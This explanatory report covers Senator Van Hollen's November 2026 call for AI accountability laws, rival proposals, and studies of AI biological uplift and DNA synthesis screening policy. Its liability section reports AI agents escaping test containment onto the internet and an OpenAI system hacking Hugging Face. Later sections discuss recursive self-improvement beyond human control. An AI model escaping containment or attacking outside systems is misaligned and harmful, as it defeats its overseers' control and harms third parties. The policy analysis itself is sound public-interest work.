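# Senator Van Hollen's November 2026 call for AI accountability laws on bioweapons and cyberattacks

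## What did Van Hollen ask Congress to do?

Chris Van Hollen is a Democratic senator from Maryland who sits on the Appropriations Committee, which drafts the bills that fund the federal government. On the night of 18 November 2026, he posted a video on the social platform X urging Congress to regulate the companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems. He asked for mandatory outside evaluations of those companies, liability for the harm they do, penalties for putting people at risk, and action on bioweapons and cyberattacks. He also asked Congress to consider banning recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, which then build even better ones. No bill came with the video. The transcript, which the southern Maryland radio station WKIK reprinted from his office's release, is under 300 words long, with only a sentence or two on most of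 the demands.

Van Hollen was responding to two corporate events. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, had released a new model the day before, and its rival Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public for the first time. He did not name the model, but the date identifies it as GPT-6.2 Astra, which *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models* (Rojas, 2026) says was released on 17 November with a cheaper companion, GPT-6.2 Sol. In *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI calls Astra its "new frontier model", a term for one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Anthropic went public on 19 November, in what CBS News, in *Sen. Van Hollen calls for legislative action*, described as the largest initial public offering in history. In the message he posted with the video, Van Hollen put the offering at $1 trillion and called AI's rapid development "great for the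 billionaire class but extremely dangerous for humanity".

Van Hollen said in the video that the new OpenAI model "creates more risks", which is fair for hacking. OpenAI reported that Astra made large gains in internal tests of finding and exploiting software flaws, according to an article on the Romanian news site Realitatea, *OpenAI a lansat GPT-6.2 Astra și Sol* (2026). The company added filters for some security requests and said it was expanding Daybreak, a programme that gives vetted security specialists tools with fewer restrictions. Otherwise, the release looked like an ordinary upgrade. Rojas reports a gain of 5.2 points over the previous Astra on a benchmark of multi-step professional work, at less than a third of the cost.

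The video was also a campaign message to Senate Democrats, showing what kind of leader Van Hollen would be when he said that the Senate had "better have a day-one plan" for AI safety. Democrats had just won majorities in both chambers of Congress, and on 12 November he had announced that he would challenge Chuck Schumer of New York, the party's Senate leader, for majority leader, as Giella (2026) recounts in *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan*. The majority leader has a large say in which bills reach the Senate floor. Senate Democrats were to choose between the two men on 1 December, and the new Congress convenes on 3 January 2027.

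### Outside evaluation

Van Hollen first called for mandatory, independent, third-party evaluation, in which a body that the company does not control tests a model or inspects the company's safety practices. AI companies have already agreed to some of this voluntarily. In September the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia signed an accord with President Donald Trump under which internal and external auditors would assess safety, as the Associated Press reported in *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026). Trump has encouraged "self-policing", and no law requires the companies to keep to the accord. Van Hollen's demand would change this by making evaluation mandatory.

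Support for compulsion goes well beyond Van Hollen. Nat Purser directs US policy at the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which wants audits of every frontier developer. Purser told the Associated Press that oversight gets harder as models grow more powerful, because people find it harder to understand why the models act as they do. That view is expected from an advocate of audits, but ten House members from both parties made a related complaint in a September letter, which FedScoop covered in *Bipartisan coalition calls on House leaders to advance AI guardrails*. They objected to relying on the companies' own "risky testing protocols" and on incident reports that the companies choose to publish.

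In the video, Van Hollen asked for evaluation "of these companies" and did not mention their models. The difference matters because testing a finished model can show whether it will help with a cyberattack, but shows little about how well the company guards the model against theft or what it does with models it has not released. Four days later, in a letter about his plans as leader, he asked for evaluation of both "models and practices", which is broader and probably more useful.

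He has not said who the evaluators would be, who would pay them, or whether a bad result would block a release. "Third party" could mean a private auditor, a government agency, or a mixture of the two. He leaned towards government in September, when he asked OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to give federal cybersecurity agencies the information they would need to assess the company's models, according to Boston 25 News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI*. Representative Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, has outlined a bill that would combine the two by having independent auditors work inside every frontier lab and report to a new federal agency, according to Common Dreams' *Citing 'Civilizational Extinction Risk,' Khanna to Intro Bill to Ban Recursive AI*.

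### Liability for harm and penalties for risk

His second demand was that companies be "accountable, liable, and responsible" for any harm they do. Liability is a legal duty to pay for harm one has caused. Van Hollen gave the example of AI agents that "escape containment and get onto the internet". An AI agent is an AI model that carries out multi-step tasks using tools such as a browser or a terminal. Containment means the technical limits meant to keep a model inside a test environment and off outside networks. To test whether an agent can break into computers, developers typically give it a closed set of machines to attack, and containment fails if the agent gets out and attacks other machines. OpenAI had disclosed a real case in July, in which one of its systems hacked another AI company, Hugging Face.

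Van Hollen also said there should be penalties "for putting people at risk". He listed this under the same number as liability, but it is a separate legal idea and arguably more demanding. If an agent got out of its test environment and spent a day on the internet without damaging anything, nobody would have a loss to recover, so a duty to pay for harm would not apply. A penalty for creating the risk still could.

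Such a penalty needs a description of the forbidden conduct, but Van Hollen did not give one or say whether he meant fines or prosecution. Khanna's plan is more specific. It would create criminal penalties for developers who disable safeguards, shutdown switches, logging or containment systems, or who knowingly deploy an unauthorised system. A prosecutor would then need to show what the developer did, whereas under a general rule against putting people at risk, the prosecutor and the company would first have to argue about how much risk is too much.

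### Bioweapons and cyberattacks

The demand that CBS News put in its headline is Van Hollen's least specific. He said that Congress needed to deal with "the very urgent matter of bioweapons and cyberattacks" but named no measure for either.

Perhaps he expected his first two demands to address bioweapons and cyberattacks. Evaluators could test whether a model helps people make a pathogen or break into a network, and the threat of liability could push companies to prevent it. Other senators explicitly connect testing to such threats. Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, has been working on a bipartisan bill that responds to AI-enabled nuclear and biological threats by requiring developers to test their models with government experts, the Hindustan Times reported in *Congress Is Suddenly Waking Up to the AI Doomsday Threat*.

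A law aimed only at AI companies would leave a lot unaddressed. Someone who wants to build a biological weapon needs materials as well as advice, and the firms that sell made-to-order DNA are mostly not AI companies. An attacker who breaks into a hospital's network exploits the hospital's weaknesses, whether or not AI found them. Van Hollen came closest to addressing this later that week when, according to Giella, he called for better infrastructure to withstand cyberattacks. Coverage from that week includes no similar remark by him about biology.

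### Recursive self-improvement

Van Hollen said that Congress should "consider banning" recursive self-improvement, which is more careful wording than some of the coverage suggests. He explained the term as AI that "begins to train AI" and gets beyond the human capacity to intervene.

That explanation combines AI that helps build AI with a loss of control, in which no one can intervene any longer. The first already exists to some degree, as the Associated Press describes today's frontier models as writing their own internal code. Banning it would affect the daily work of every leading lab. A ban on loss of control would apply only after the danger had arrived, unless it also prohibited the steps that lead there, which someone would then have to define.

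Other lawmakers have approached self-improving AI differently. Khanna's proposed temporary ban covers AI that can improve itself and modify its own objectives without human input. That is narrower than "AI begins to train AI", since a lab whose engineers approve each change might fall outside it. Senator Jim Banks, a Republican, wrote to the Trump administration in June about AI that could improve itself without human intervention. Instead of a ban, he wanted agencies to take the possibility into account in voluntary federal testing, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Oversight Should Keep Up With Latest Models, GOP Senator Says* (2026). Van Hollen has not said which of these versions he wants Congress to consider.

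### Workers, electricity bills and privacy

Before he turned to safety, Van Hollen briefly raised three other concerns: protecting workers, keeping data centers from raising household electricity bills, and privacy. He already had a detailed proposal only for electricity. His office had announced a bill meant to keep the cost of new data centers off other customers' bills, prevent the centers from overloading the grid, and attach labor standards to the work. Seven Democratic senators cosponsored it, including Dick Durbin of Illinois and Cory Booker of New Jersey. On jobs, he had introduced the Ready to Work Act in September, which would connect long-term unemployed people with training. On privacy, he said in the video only that "we need to deal with" it.

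### The press conference and the two letters

On Thursday 19 November, Van Hollen repeated these themes at a press conference at the Capitol. He called for mandatory safeguards, liability when AI products cause harm, and changes to Senate procedure to stop powerful corporate interests from stalling bills indefinitely (Popli, 2026, *Van Hollen Puts AI at Center of His Challenge to Schumer*). He said the Senate "moves like a glacier" compared with the risks it faces.

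Van Hollen's most concrete request was for changes to Senate rules. With Senators Jeff Merkley and Tim Kaine, he endorsed a package from Merkley, an Oregon Democrat, and Steve Daines, a Montana Republican, according to Talking Points Memo's *Van Hollen Wants Reform on Senate Rules*. One change would give bipartisan bills that have cleared committee a faster route to the floor, where they would need a two-thirds majority to pass, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Regulation Emerges as Key Issue in Chris Van Hollen's Bid* (2026). Two-thirds is more than the 60 votes the Senate normally needs to end debate. The faster route would therefore help widely supported AI bills that nobody has scheduled, but not bills backed almost entirely by Democrats.

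The same day, Senator John Hickenlooper (2026) of Colorado, who had endorsed neither candidate, wrote to both to ask for their plans. His one-page letter overlaps a great deal with the video. He too wanted a "day-one plan", third-party evaluation and accountability for AI companies, and wanted Congress to "consider banning" recursive self-improvement. He listed "cyber and biorisk" as national security problems for the next leader to mitigate, again without naming a measure. He also asked how best to promote competition and open-source innovation and suggested a Senate select committee on AI, neither of which is in the video.

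Van Hollen replied on 22 November with a three-page letter, which his office posted on his Senate website. He divided his agenda into "three buckets": moving bipartisan AI bills through the Senate at once, setting up a joint committee of both chambers, and strengthening oversight by the existing committees. The comparison below relies on the letter as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Van Hollen AI Plan* (2026) and on accounts by Giella and IBTimes UK.

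| Subject | Van Hollen's video, 18 November | Hickenlooper's letter, 19 November | Van Hollen's reply, 22 November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timing | A "day-one plan" | A "day-one plan" | "Basic safety measures" in the first 100 days, as a goal |
| Outside evaluation | Mandatory, of companies | A "robust third-party evaluation ecosystem" | Mandatory, of leading companies' models and practices |
| Liability | For any harm companies do | "Clear rules of the road" on accountability | For products, and for risks from internal development |
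| Unreleased models | Only by way of the escaped-agent example | No mention | Liability extends to models the developer never means to publish |
| Penalties | For putting people at risk | No mention | No penalty specified |
| Biological weapons | "Very urgent"; no measure | Mitigate; no measure | No mention in the three accounts |
| Cyberattacks | "Very urgent"; no measure | Mitigate; no measure | Recent disruptions cited; no separate measure in the three accounts |
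| Export controls | No mention | No mention | Legislation to strengthen them |
| Recursive self-improvement | Consider a ban | Consider a ban | Joint committee to examine urgently whether to ban it |
| New committee | No mention | Senate select committee | Joint committee of both chambers |
| Office of Technology Assessment | No mention | No mention | Revive it |
| Electricity bills | Protect households | A worry; no measure | Legislation to protect families and small businesses |

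Press accounts of the reply differ on recursive self-improvement. Giella writes that Van Hollen thinks legislation should prohibit it. In the sentence Bot Mutiny quotes, Van Hollen says only that the joint committee "should urgently examine whether to prohibit" it. The quotation is better evidence than the paraphrase, and it fits the video, where he spoke of considering a ban. As of 22 November, Van Hollen had not endorsed a ban but wanted the proposed committee to consider one.

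It is harder to tell whether the three-page reply addressed biological weapons. Hickenlooper had raised biological risk by name, but none of the three accounts reports a passage on it, and the one national security bill they describe concerns exports. Reporters may have left out a brief mention, but it would be odd for all three to omit a substantial biosecurity proposal when CBS News had led with bioweapons only days before.

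The most significant addition in Van Hollen's reply is that developers should be liable for "risks created by their internal development" as well as for the products they sell. This would cover unreleased models, which the video left out even though the agent in his own example might never have been offered to customers. It also blurs the distinction between liability and penalties. People normally sue over harm, and if a risk never causes any, the company has no particular person to compensate. He meant either something closer to a fine or liability for harm that results from such risks, and the bill's drafters would have to choose.

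Export controls were new as well. These laws restrict what American companies may sell abroad, and in AI the argument is chiefly about the advanced chips used to train and run models. *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026) includes a 30 November statement by Representative Jim Himes, a Connecticut Democrat, that the House Intelligence Committee was well placed to ask how companies or buyers may have evaded the controls and why Nvidia's most advanced chips had ended up in China. Stronger controls might slow Chinese developers, but they would put no new safety duty on OpenAI or Anthropic, whose conduct was the subject of the video. Van Hollen did not say which controls he would tighten.

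The remaining proposals are about Congress's own competence. Giella reports that Van Hollen wants to bring back the Office of Technology Assessment, an agency that gave Congress technical advice from the 1970s until lawmakers stopped funding it in 1995. The new version would be independent of the executive branch. Neither Bot Mutiny nor IBTimes UK mentions this proposal, but it may still be important, because members who have to write rules for evaluating frontier models will need advice from people who don't work for the companies or the White House. Van Hollen also preferred a joint committee to Hickenlooper's Senate-only one, telling reporters that AI "covers so many different areas", according to Boston 25 News' *Senator proposes select committee on AI*.

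The reply gives more detail, but it is still a candidate's letter. Bot Mutiny points out that it contains no bill text or cost estimate, names no agency to enforce the rules, and doesn't define which companies count as "leading". That definition would matter a lot in practice, because a law that covers only a handful of American labs would be very different from one that also covers smaller firms and the publishers of freely downloadable models.

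### His earlier record on AI

Van Hollen had been active on AI for about a year before the video, mostly through letters to officials and companies. In December 2025 he objected to Trump's executive order against state AI laws. The senators who introduced a bill to undo the order in March 2026 said that it could cause states to lose federal funds for regulating AI. *Schatz, colleagues introduce legislation to repeal Trump's AI Moratorium* (Maui Now, 2026) names Brian Schatz of Hawaii and five other senators behind the bill, but not Van Hollen.

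In February 2026 Van Hollen took Anthropic's side against the Pentagon. The Defense Department had threatened to end the company's contract, label it a "supply-chain risk", and possibly use the Defense Production Act against it, a law that lets the government direct private industry. In *Van Hollen, Markey Demand Hegseth Stop Pressure Campaign Against Anthropic*, his office attributed the threats to Anthropic's refusal to enable mass surveillance and autonomous warfare. He and Edward Markey of Massachusetts urged the department to negotiate in good faith with all its AI contractors. Nine months later he cited Anthropic's share sale as a reason for Congress to act quickly, so he does not seem to treat AI companies as either allies or opponents.

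He also questioned how the government uses AI. According to an announcement republished by Capitol Releases, he joined Jon Ossoff of Georgia and four other senators in demanding answers about the Pentagon's plan to run Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI, on its networks, after reports that Grok had promoted antisemitic content. Giella writes that he also led calls for the Federal Aviation Administration to pause an AI tool for managing air traffic until it had done more testing. He, Sheldon Whitehouse and Martin Heinrich are investigating eight AI companies over twelve planned data center projects that would run on new gas plants, his office announced in *Van Hollen, Whitehouse, Heinrich Probe AI Companies*.

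The danger of AI escaping human control became prominent in Van Hollen's work in September 2026, when a researcher's public resignation from Anthropic alarmed many members of Congress. Besides his request to Altman, he called for urgent talks with China on safety guardrails and testing, the Hindustan Times reported. On 23 September he and Ben Ray Luján of New Mexico urged Trump to negotiate with China over standards for developing, testing and using frontier models (Keith, 2026, *Luján Calls for Bipartisan Senate Select Committee on AI*). Maria Cantwell of Washington and other Democrats backed the appeal. *Cantwell & Colleagues Push Trump To Negotiate AI Guardrails With Xi Jinping*, a Senate Commerce Committee release, describes the goal as a formal agreement between the two countries.

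Two months later he asked for tighter export controls in addition to the talks. The two can go together, as arms control and sanctions often have. But Chinese negotiators would presumably want to bargain over the controls, and Van Hollen has not said whether he would trade any of them for a safety agreement.

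## How much does AI help someone make a biological weapon, and which laws would reduce the risk?

Van Hollen called bioweapons "very urgent" but proposed nothing specific against them. The urgency depends on how much AI adds to what an attacker could already do. In the best experiment on this question, run in the summer of 2025, beginners with AI did no better at a set of laboratory tasks than beginners with only the internet. That result is only partly reassuring, because models have improved a great deal since then and trained biologists may get more out of them than beginners do. Congress already has bills that would require sellers of made-to-order DNA to check their orders and customers. These bills would be worth passing even if the AI risk turned out to be small.

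### Where a model could help

Making and using a biological weapon takes roughly four things: knowledge of what to make and how, materials and equipment, laboratory skill, and a way to release the agent. An attempt fails if any one of these is missing.

Language models help most with knowledge. They can explain published science, draft a plan and answer follow-up questions. They can also suggest why an experiment failed, which partly replaces an experienced colleague. They help less with getting materials, which someone still has to sell or hand over. There is almost no public evidence on whether they help with releasing a weapon, which nobody can test realistically.

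The laboratory stage may become automated. Earlier in 2026, OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks connected the model GPT-5 to an automated laboratory and tested more than 36,000 reaction mixtures. The cost of producing a benchmark protein fell from $698 to $422 a gram, according to Hindustan Times' *Biosecurity needs upkeep. India can make it affordable*, though people still had to keep the laboratory running. This is far from an AI agent making a weapon. Homeland Security Newswire's *The Biological Risk of Agentic AI, Pt. 1*, which warns about the risks of agents, acknowledges that no public evidence shows an agent has started a bioweapons project on its own, bought biological materials or made a dangerous organism unsupervised.

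### What a quiz score leaves out

Researchers try to measure uplift, meaning how much better a person does at a harmful task with an AI model than with other available resources. A biology quiz for models can't measure this, because no person takes part and there is no comparison with what people can do without the model. A model could answer 90% of the questions correctly and still provide almost no uplift, either because a patient person could have found the same answers with a search engine or because the person using the model can't put them into practice.

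In early 2025, OpenAI's model o3 beat 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities, according to *Five lessons from AI biology RCT* (2026), a post by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Developers used to cite below-expert scores on such tests to help rule out danger. They can no longer do so for most of these tests because models now outscore experts, but a high score doesn't establish that a model is dangerous.

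Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, came closer to measuring uplift by testing people. They compared novices on eight sets of biosecurity-related tasks done on a computer. Those with large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI behind chatbots, were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). Novices with AI also beat experts with only the internet on three of the four task sets that had expert scores. The models often did better alone than when novices used them, so the novices weren't getting all the help available.

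That is genuine uplift, and large, but only at answering questions.

### The laboratory trial

The largest public test of whether AI helps people do laboratory work comes from Active Site, a research organisation in Cambridge, Massachusetts. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, to two groups. One group of 77 could use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The other 76 could use the internet with AI tools blocked.

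Both groups worked for eight weeks, in 39 four-hour sessions, on five tasks that together stand in for building a virus from its genetic sequence. They received safety training and a four-hour lesson in using chatbots, but no instruction in the laboratory work. The models ran without safety classifiers, the filters that block dangerous requests, so filtering can't explain the result.

Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). These numbers are too small for the difference to be meaningful. Experts and experienced forecasters had predicted 27% with AI and 12% without, so they overestimated both how well beginners would do and how much AI would help them.

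AI did seem to help with some of the work. In the AI group, 68.8% succeeded at growing living cells, compared with 55.3% of the others, a difference just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that Hong and colleagues tracked. They pooled all the tasks and estimated that AI made a beginner about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical one. The plausible range ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so AI could have slightly lowered the chance of success or more than doubled it.

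The trial was too small for its purpose. So few people finished that it had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success on the core tasks. It also left out some of the hardest parts of a real project, because participants had a fully equipped laboratory and did not have to buy anything or combine the tasks into one continuous project. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that AI developers set up, helped fund the trial and had a seat on the advisory board, although Hong and colleagues write that funders had no authority over the design.

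It isn't clear how much uplift of this kind would raise the chance of an attack. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, experts and forecasters thought the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak would double if a future trial found a fivefold uplift. The upper end of Active Site's estimate is about half that uplift. These forecasts are judgments that nobody can check against a record of past attacks, but they give some idea of scale.

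### Why the tests and the trial disagree

One explanation is that question tests make the models look more helpful than they are. Experts write the questions, using the right technical terms and including the relevant facts. A beginner with a failed experiment may not know which facts are relevant, and may not notice when the answer is wrong. In the Active Site trial, 40% of the people with AI never uploaded a picture to the model, and those who used AI most did no better at growing cells than those who used it least. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single model.

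Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) found in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* that the models had often given participants bad advice, which partly explains the result. Their review, done for SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, and the research institute RAND, covered the participants' chats and notebooks. Many people took the result as evidence for "tacit knowledge", the know-how that comes only from practice. If that were the whole explanation, better models would make little difference.

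Their clearest example is a step that participants could do entirely on a computer, choosing materials from a stock that the organisers supplied. By the original count, 56 of the 60 people with AI who reached this step chose correctly. Only 12 people then completed the task, so hands-on skill looked like the main obstacle. But Rodriguez and colleagues found from the notebooks that many of the 56 had requested wrong items along with the right ones, and that by their last attempt 27 of the 60 were using a wrong combination. Another four had the right materials but the wrong method. That left 29 people who could have succeeded at the bench. The 12 who did are 41% of that group, about twice the success rate that the original count implied.

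The 41% may be too high for beginners in general, because people who chose correctly may also have been better at the rest of the work. The finding still matters for policy because a new model can fix bad advice but not a user's lack of practice. Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes and handle badly worded questions better.

Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026), also of SecureBio, go further in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*. They argue that the simplest route to misuse needs only basic laboratory skills, so inexperience is a weak protection. Their combined laboratory experience of about 60 years deserves some weight, but nearly all of Active Site's participants failed to complete the core tasks in eight weeks. The argument and this result could both be right if a determined person would keep going for much longer.

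Repeating the Active Site trial with current models would do more to settle how much AI helps than further argument would. METR's post proposes running such a trial about every six months. The Active Site trial cost $1.9 million, a tiny sum for the federal government, and Van Hollen could seek funding for a repeat through the Appropriations Committee.

### Trained biologists

*LLMs didn't help novices build viruses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that AI help for experts matters more than help for beginners and will come first. Experts already have the lab skills and can tell good advice from bad, so the obstacles that held back Active Site's participants would matter much less to them.

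Developers' own tests give this some support. In the 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a report that accompanies the model, Anthropic described trials in which PhD-level biologists planned biological work on paper. Those with AI averaged 0.64 and those with only the internet averaged 0.37, although the graders judged none of the plans fully workable. Planning on paper is closer to a question test than to a laboratory trial, so the gap could be smaller in the laboratory. In its post, METR warns that laboratory studies of expert teams will be much harder to run, partly because experts are harder to recruit and the research itself could be dangerous.

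Anthropic published more about biology in September 2026. Último Segundo's *Anthropic bloqueia tentativas de criar armas biológicas com IA* (2026) reports that the company ran a small experiment on basic laboratory procedures in 2024 and found no sign that its model Claude helped. In a later trial, participants had up to two days to write a hypothetical plan for obtaining biological weapons. Those who used Claude Opus 4 without its usual protections scored higher and made fewer serious errors than those with only the internet. Anthropic then turned on stronger safeguards, including automatic systems that check requests and answers, because it could no longer confidently rule out that the model would help people with a basic scientific education. Anthropic needed less evidence for that decision than it would need to show that the model does help them.

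The company also disclosed that it had stopped several attempts by scientists during 2026 to use its models for research that could contribute to biological weapons. Some of the requests appear to have come from state laboratories abroad, according to Enikos's Greek summary of a *New York Times* analysis. Scientists at a state laboratory would already have training, equipment and money. Their requests show that capable people think AI is worth asking, but not how much the answers would have helped them. Drew Endy, a synthetic biologist at Stanford University, told the newspaper that chatbots currently had a fairly limited net effect on biosecurity risk. He thought that could change with models built specifically for biology.

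### The viruses that alarmed Bernie Sanders

In an August letter to the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont cited work done with models of that kind. He wrote that AI had been used "for the first time ever to create new viruses" and warned that, in the wrong hands, such work could lead to weapons that kill tens of millions of people, Common Dreams reported.

The viruses he meant infect bacteria. In *Generative design of bacteriophages with genome language models*, King, Driscoll and colleagues (2026) used two models, Evo 1 and Evo 2, which learn patterns from DNA much as chatbots learn them from text. They had the models write thousands of complete genomes, using a well-studied natural virus of the bacterium *E. coli* as the template, and picked the most promising. They built 285 of these, and 16 produced working viruses, according to Xinhua's *AI used to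 design novel bacteriophage genomes in the lab* (2026). A mixture of the new viruses quickly overcame bacteria that had become resistant to the natural one, which is why doctors might want them. The experiment did not give the viruses a way to infect people.

Sanders was right that nobody had reported a complete AI-written genome before this work, but the results he presented as news "this week" were nearly eleven months old. The same team had posted them on 17 September 2025, and Science News' *AI generated its first working genome* covered them then. Researchers had already made poliovirus, which does infect people, from synthetic DNA in 2002.

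He had better reason to worry about what comes next. The developers of the Evo models deliberately left viruses that infect humans out of the training data. In a commentary in *Science*, Thomas Inglesby and Moritz Hanke of Johns Hopkins University praised that safeguard but warned that someone could partly undo it by training the model further on data about pathogens. According to Kovac's *AI just created a virus not found in nature and scientists*, they called it an open question how easy that would be.

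Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA* points out that even a relatively lightweight biology model can design viruses of this kind if it's trained on good genetic data. A law that covers only the largest general-purpose models would therefore miss such a biology model, and Van Hollen's demands all concern the companies that make those general-purpose models.

### How DNA sellers screen orders

Inglesby and Hanke's remedy was a law on the sale of genetic material. Biologists routinely order DNA and its chemical relative RNA online. The customer sends a sequence, which is a string of chemical letters, and the seller makes the molecule and ships it. Synthesis screening adds checks before anything leaves the building:

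1. Software compares the order with a list of "sequences of concern", stretches of genetic code linked to dangerous pathogens or toxins.
2. The seller confirms who the customer is and whether they have a legitimate use for the order.
3. If something looks wrong, the seller investigates, and can refuse the order and report it to the authorities.
4. The seller keeps a record, so that investigators can trace a dangerous sequence back to its buyer.

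DNA synthesis screening began as a voluntary practice. The poliovirus experiment showed how someone could misuse DNA synthesis, and private companies wrote the first screening software in the mid-2000s, according to *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026). In April 2024 the Biden administration published a framework under which researchers with federal life science grants would have to buy from sellers that followed it, according to ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*. The framework let each seller choose its own screening software, according to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security.

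In October 2025 researchers reported in *Science* that some protein sequences redesigned with AI could get past screening software in computer tests, according to the *Hindustan Times* article on biosecurity upkeep. They did not show that the redesigned proteins would be dangerous, and the software's makers shipped fixes before the paper came out. Still, screening software needs regular updates, as antivirus software does, and those updates need funding.

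Software that checks each piece of DNA separately can also miss a dangerous sequence that a buyer has split up. Researchers at Ben-Gurion University in Israel have built a tool that assesses an order as a whole. On their test data, it caught every disguised sequence without a false alarm, according to Tin Tức's *Israel phát triển công cụ ngăn việc lợi dụng ADN tổng hợp*. But it can only assess what one seller receives. To catch a buyer who uses several sellers, investigators would need records they can combine, which is a good reason for a law to require record-keeping as well as screening.

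### The new federal policy

On 5 November 2026, less than two weeks before Van Hollen's video, the White House replaced the 2024 framework with a stricter one. *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, by two biosecurity specialists at the Nuclear Threat Initiative, explains that anyone who receives federal life science funding must buy synthetic DNA and RNA only from certified suppliers. Those suppliers must screen every order of 50 or more chemical letters with software that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has verified. They must also check their customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years.

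NIST will also test suppliers by trying to get dangerous orders past them. Previously, the government relied largely on suppliers' own assurances. The policy also covers benchtop synthesizers, machines that make DNA in the customer's own laboratory. New machines must refuse any job that a verified screening system hasn't authorised, with an exception for limited offline use. A laboratory that breaks the rules can lose its funding immediately and be ineligible for up to five years, and one researcher's violation can count against a whole university. The rules take full effect in October 2027.

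This substantially tightens the rules for laboratories with federal grants, but a private company or an individual with no federal money can still buy from a seller that checks nothing. Many sellers will probably screen everyone once they have a system in place, since two procedures are a nuisance to run, but a seller that serves only private customers has little reason to pay for screening.

*美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026) summarises in Chinese what three biosecurity experts told *Science*. Endy called the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress, but doubted that NIST would get the money to do so much work so quickly. Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology thought the policy would make misuse harder and hoped it would push companies to screen all their customers. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins noted that the policy doesn't reach beyond the United States or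 restrict the many benchtop machines that laboratories already own. She also pointed out that biologists can alter organisms without ordering synthetic DNA. Because no screening law would fix that last problem, she wants more spending on vaccines and hospital readiness.

Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, argues that even a law limited to the United States could spread screening further than a treaty would, because foreign sellers who want American customers would have to meet American standards. Britain, the European Union and New Zealand are also working on their own rules. Sentinel Bio, a funder that also supported the Active Site trial, wants more than 80% of providers to screen both orders and customers by 2030, and 90% to spot dangerous sequences in realistic tests (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026, *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*).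 Even if the world reached both targets, up to a fifth of providers might not be screening properly, and a determined buyer could still order from one of them.

### What Congress has in front of it

Lawmakers have been trying to close the gap for private buyers. The Securing Gene Synthesis Act was the first bill to propose mandatory standards, according to ARI (2026), an advocacy group that supports screening. Five Republicans and five Democrats later signed a letter asking the White House to require screening.

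Two bipartisan bills were pending in November 2026, S. 3741 in the Senate and H.R. 10197 in the House. According to PolicySoup's *H.R. 10197 (119th)* (2026), the House bill was introduced only on 31 August and went to the Energy and Commerce Committee. Both bills will lapse if they don't pass before the current Congress ends on 3 January, and supporters would then have to reintroduce them. The NTI specialists want sponsors to merge the two early in the new Congress. The version they prefer would cover every provider, reseller and manufacturer of benchtop machines, whoever the customer is. The Commerce Department would have a year to write binding rules, and NIST would test the screening software, including against sequences designed with AI.

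A statute would also last longer than the November policy. That policy is an executive action that a later president can revise, and it makes NIST's duties "subject to the availability of funding".

The chief executives Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Sam Altman of OpenAI were among the backers of an open letter of 3 June 2026, Semafor reported. The letter called on Congress to make nucleic acid synthesis screening and record-keeping mandatory, and on states to consider their own requirements. GEN's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) reprints the text, which is more careful about AI than some of the coverage. Its signatories call the evidence on present-day threats "genuinely mixed" and say that the case for screening doesn't depend on any particular view of AI.

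Calling for rules on DNA sellers is convenient for AI executives because the letter asks for no new duty on AI companies, but the proposal could still be right. Major American DNA companies have also endorsed legislation for the whole market, since responsible firms currently compete with others that skip the checks. According to Enikos, Amodei went further than the letter when he proposed in September to ban using AI to produce biological weapons and to ban companies from letting their customers do so.

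The letter prompted an inquiry from Senator Jon Ossoff, a Georgia Democrat. In May 2025, President Trump had ordered a replacement for the 2024 framework within 90 days. More than 400 days later none had appeared, so Ossoff asked the White House science office for its status and release date, with answers due by 17 July 2026 (Office of Sen. Jon Ossoff (2026)). *Sen. Ossoff Raising Concerns About Bioterrorism & Biosafety Associated with Artificial Intelligence* argued for both screening and traceability. The policy came out almost four months after Ossoff's deadline. It answers his main question but does not cover research without federal funding, which his letter also asked about.

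Two older bills from Ted Budd, a North Carolina Republican, and Edward Markey focus on preparation. One would require the health secretary to write a strategy for responding to the misuse of AI, particularly for biological or chemical weapons. The other would require a federal official to assess the risks from advances in AI and report to Congress, according to Office of Sen. Ted Budd's *Budd, Markey Introduce Bipartisan Bills to Prepare for AI Threats*. Neither bill would restrict what sellers ship or what developers release. They could still be useful if the assessments included funding for new laboratory trials, which the government badly needs.

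### Rules for DNA sellers or duties for AI developers?

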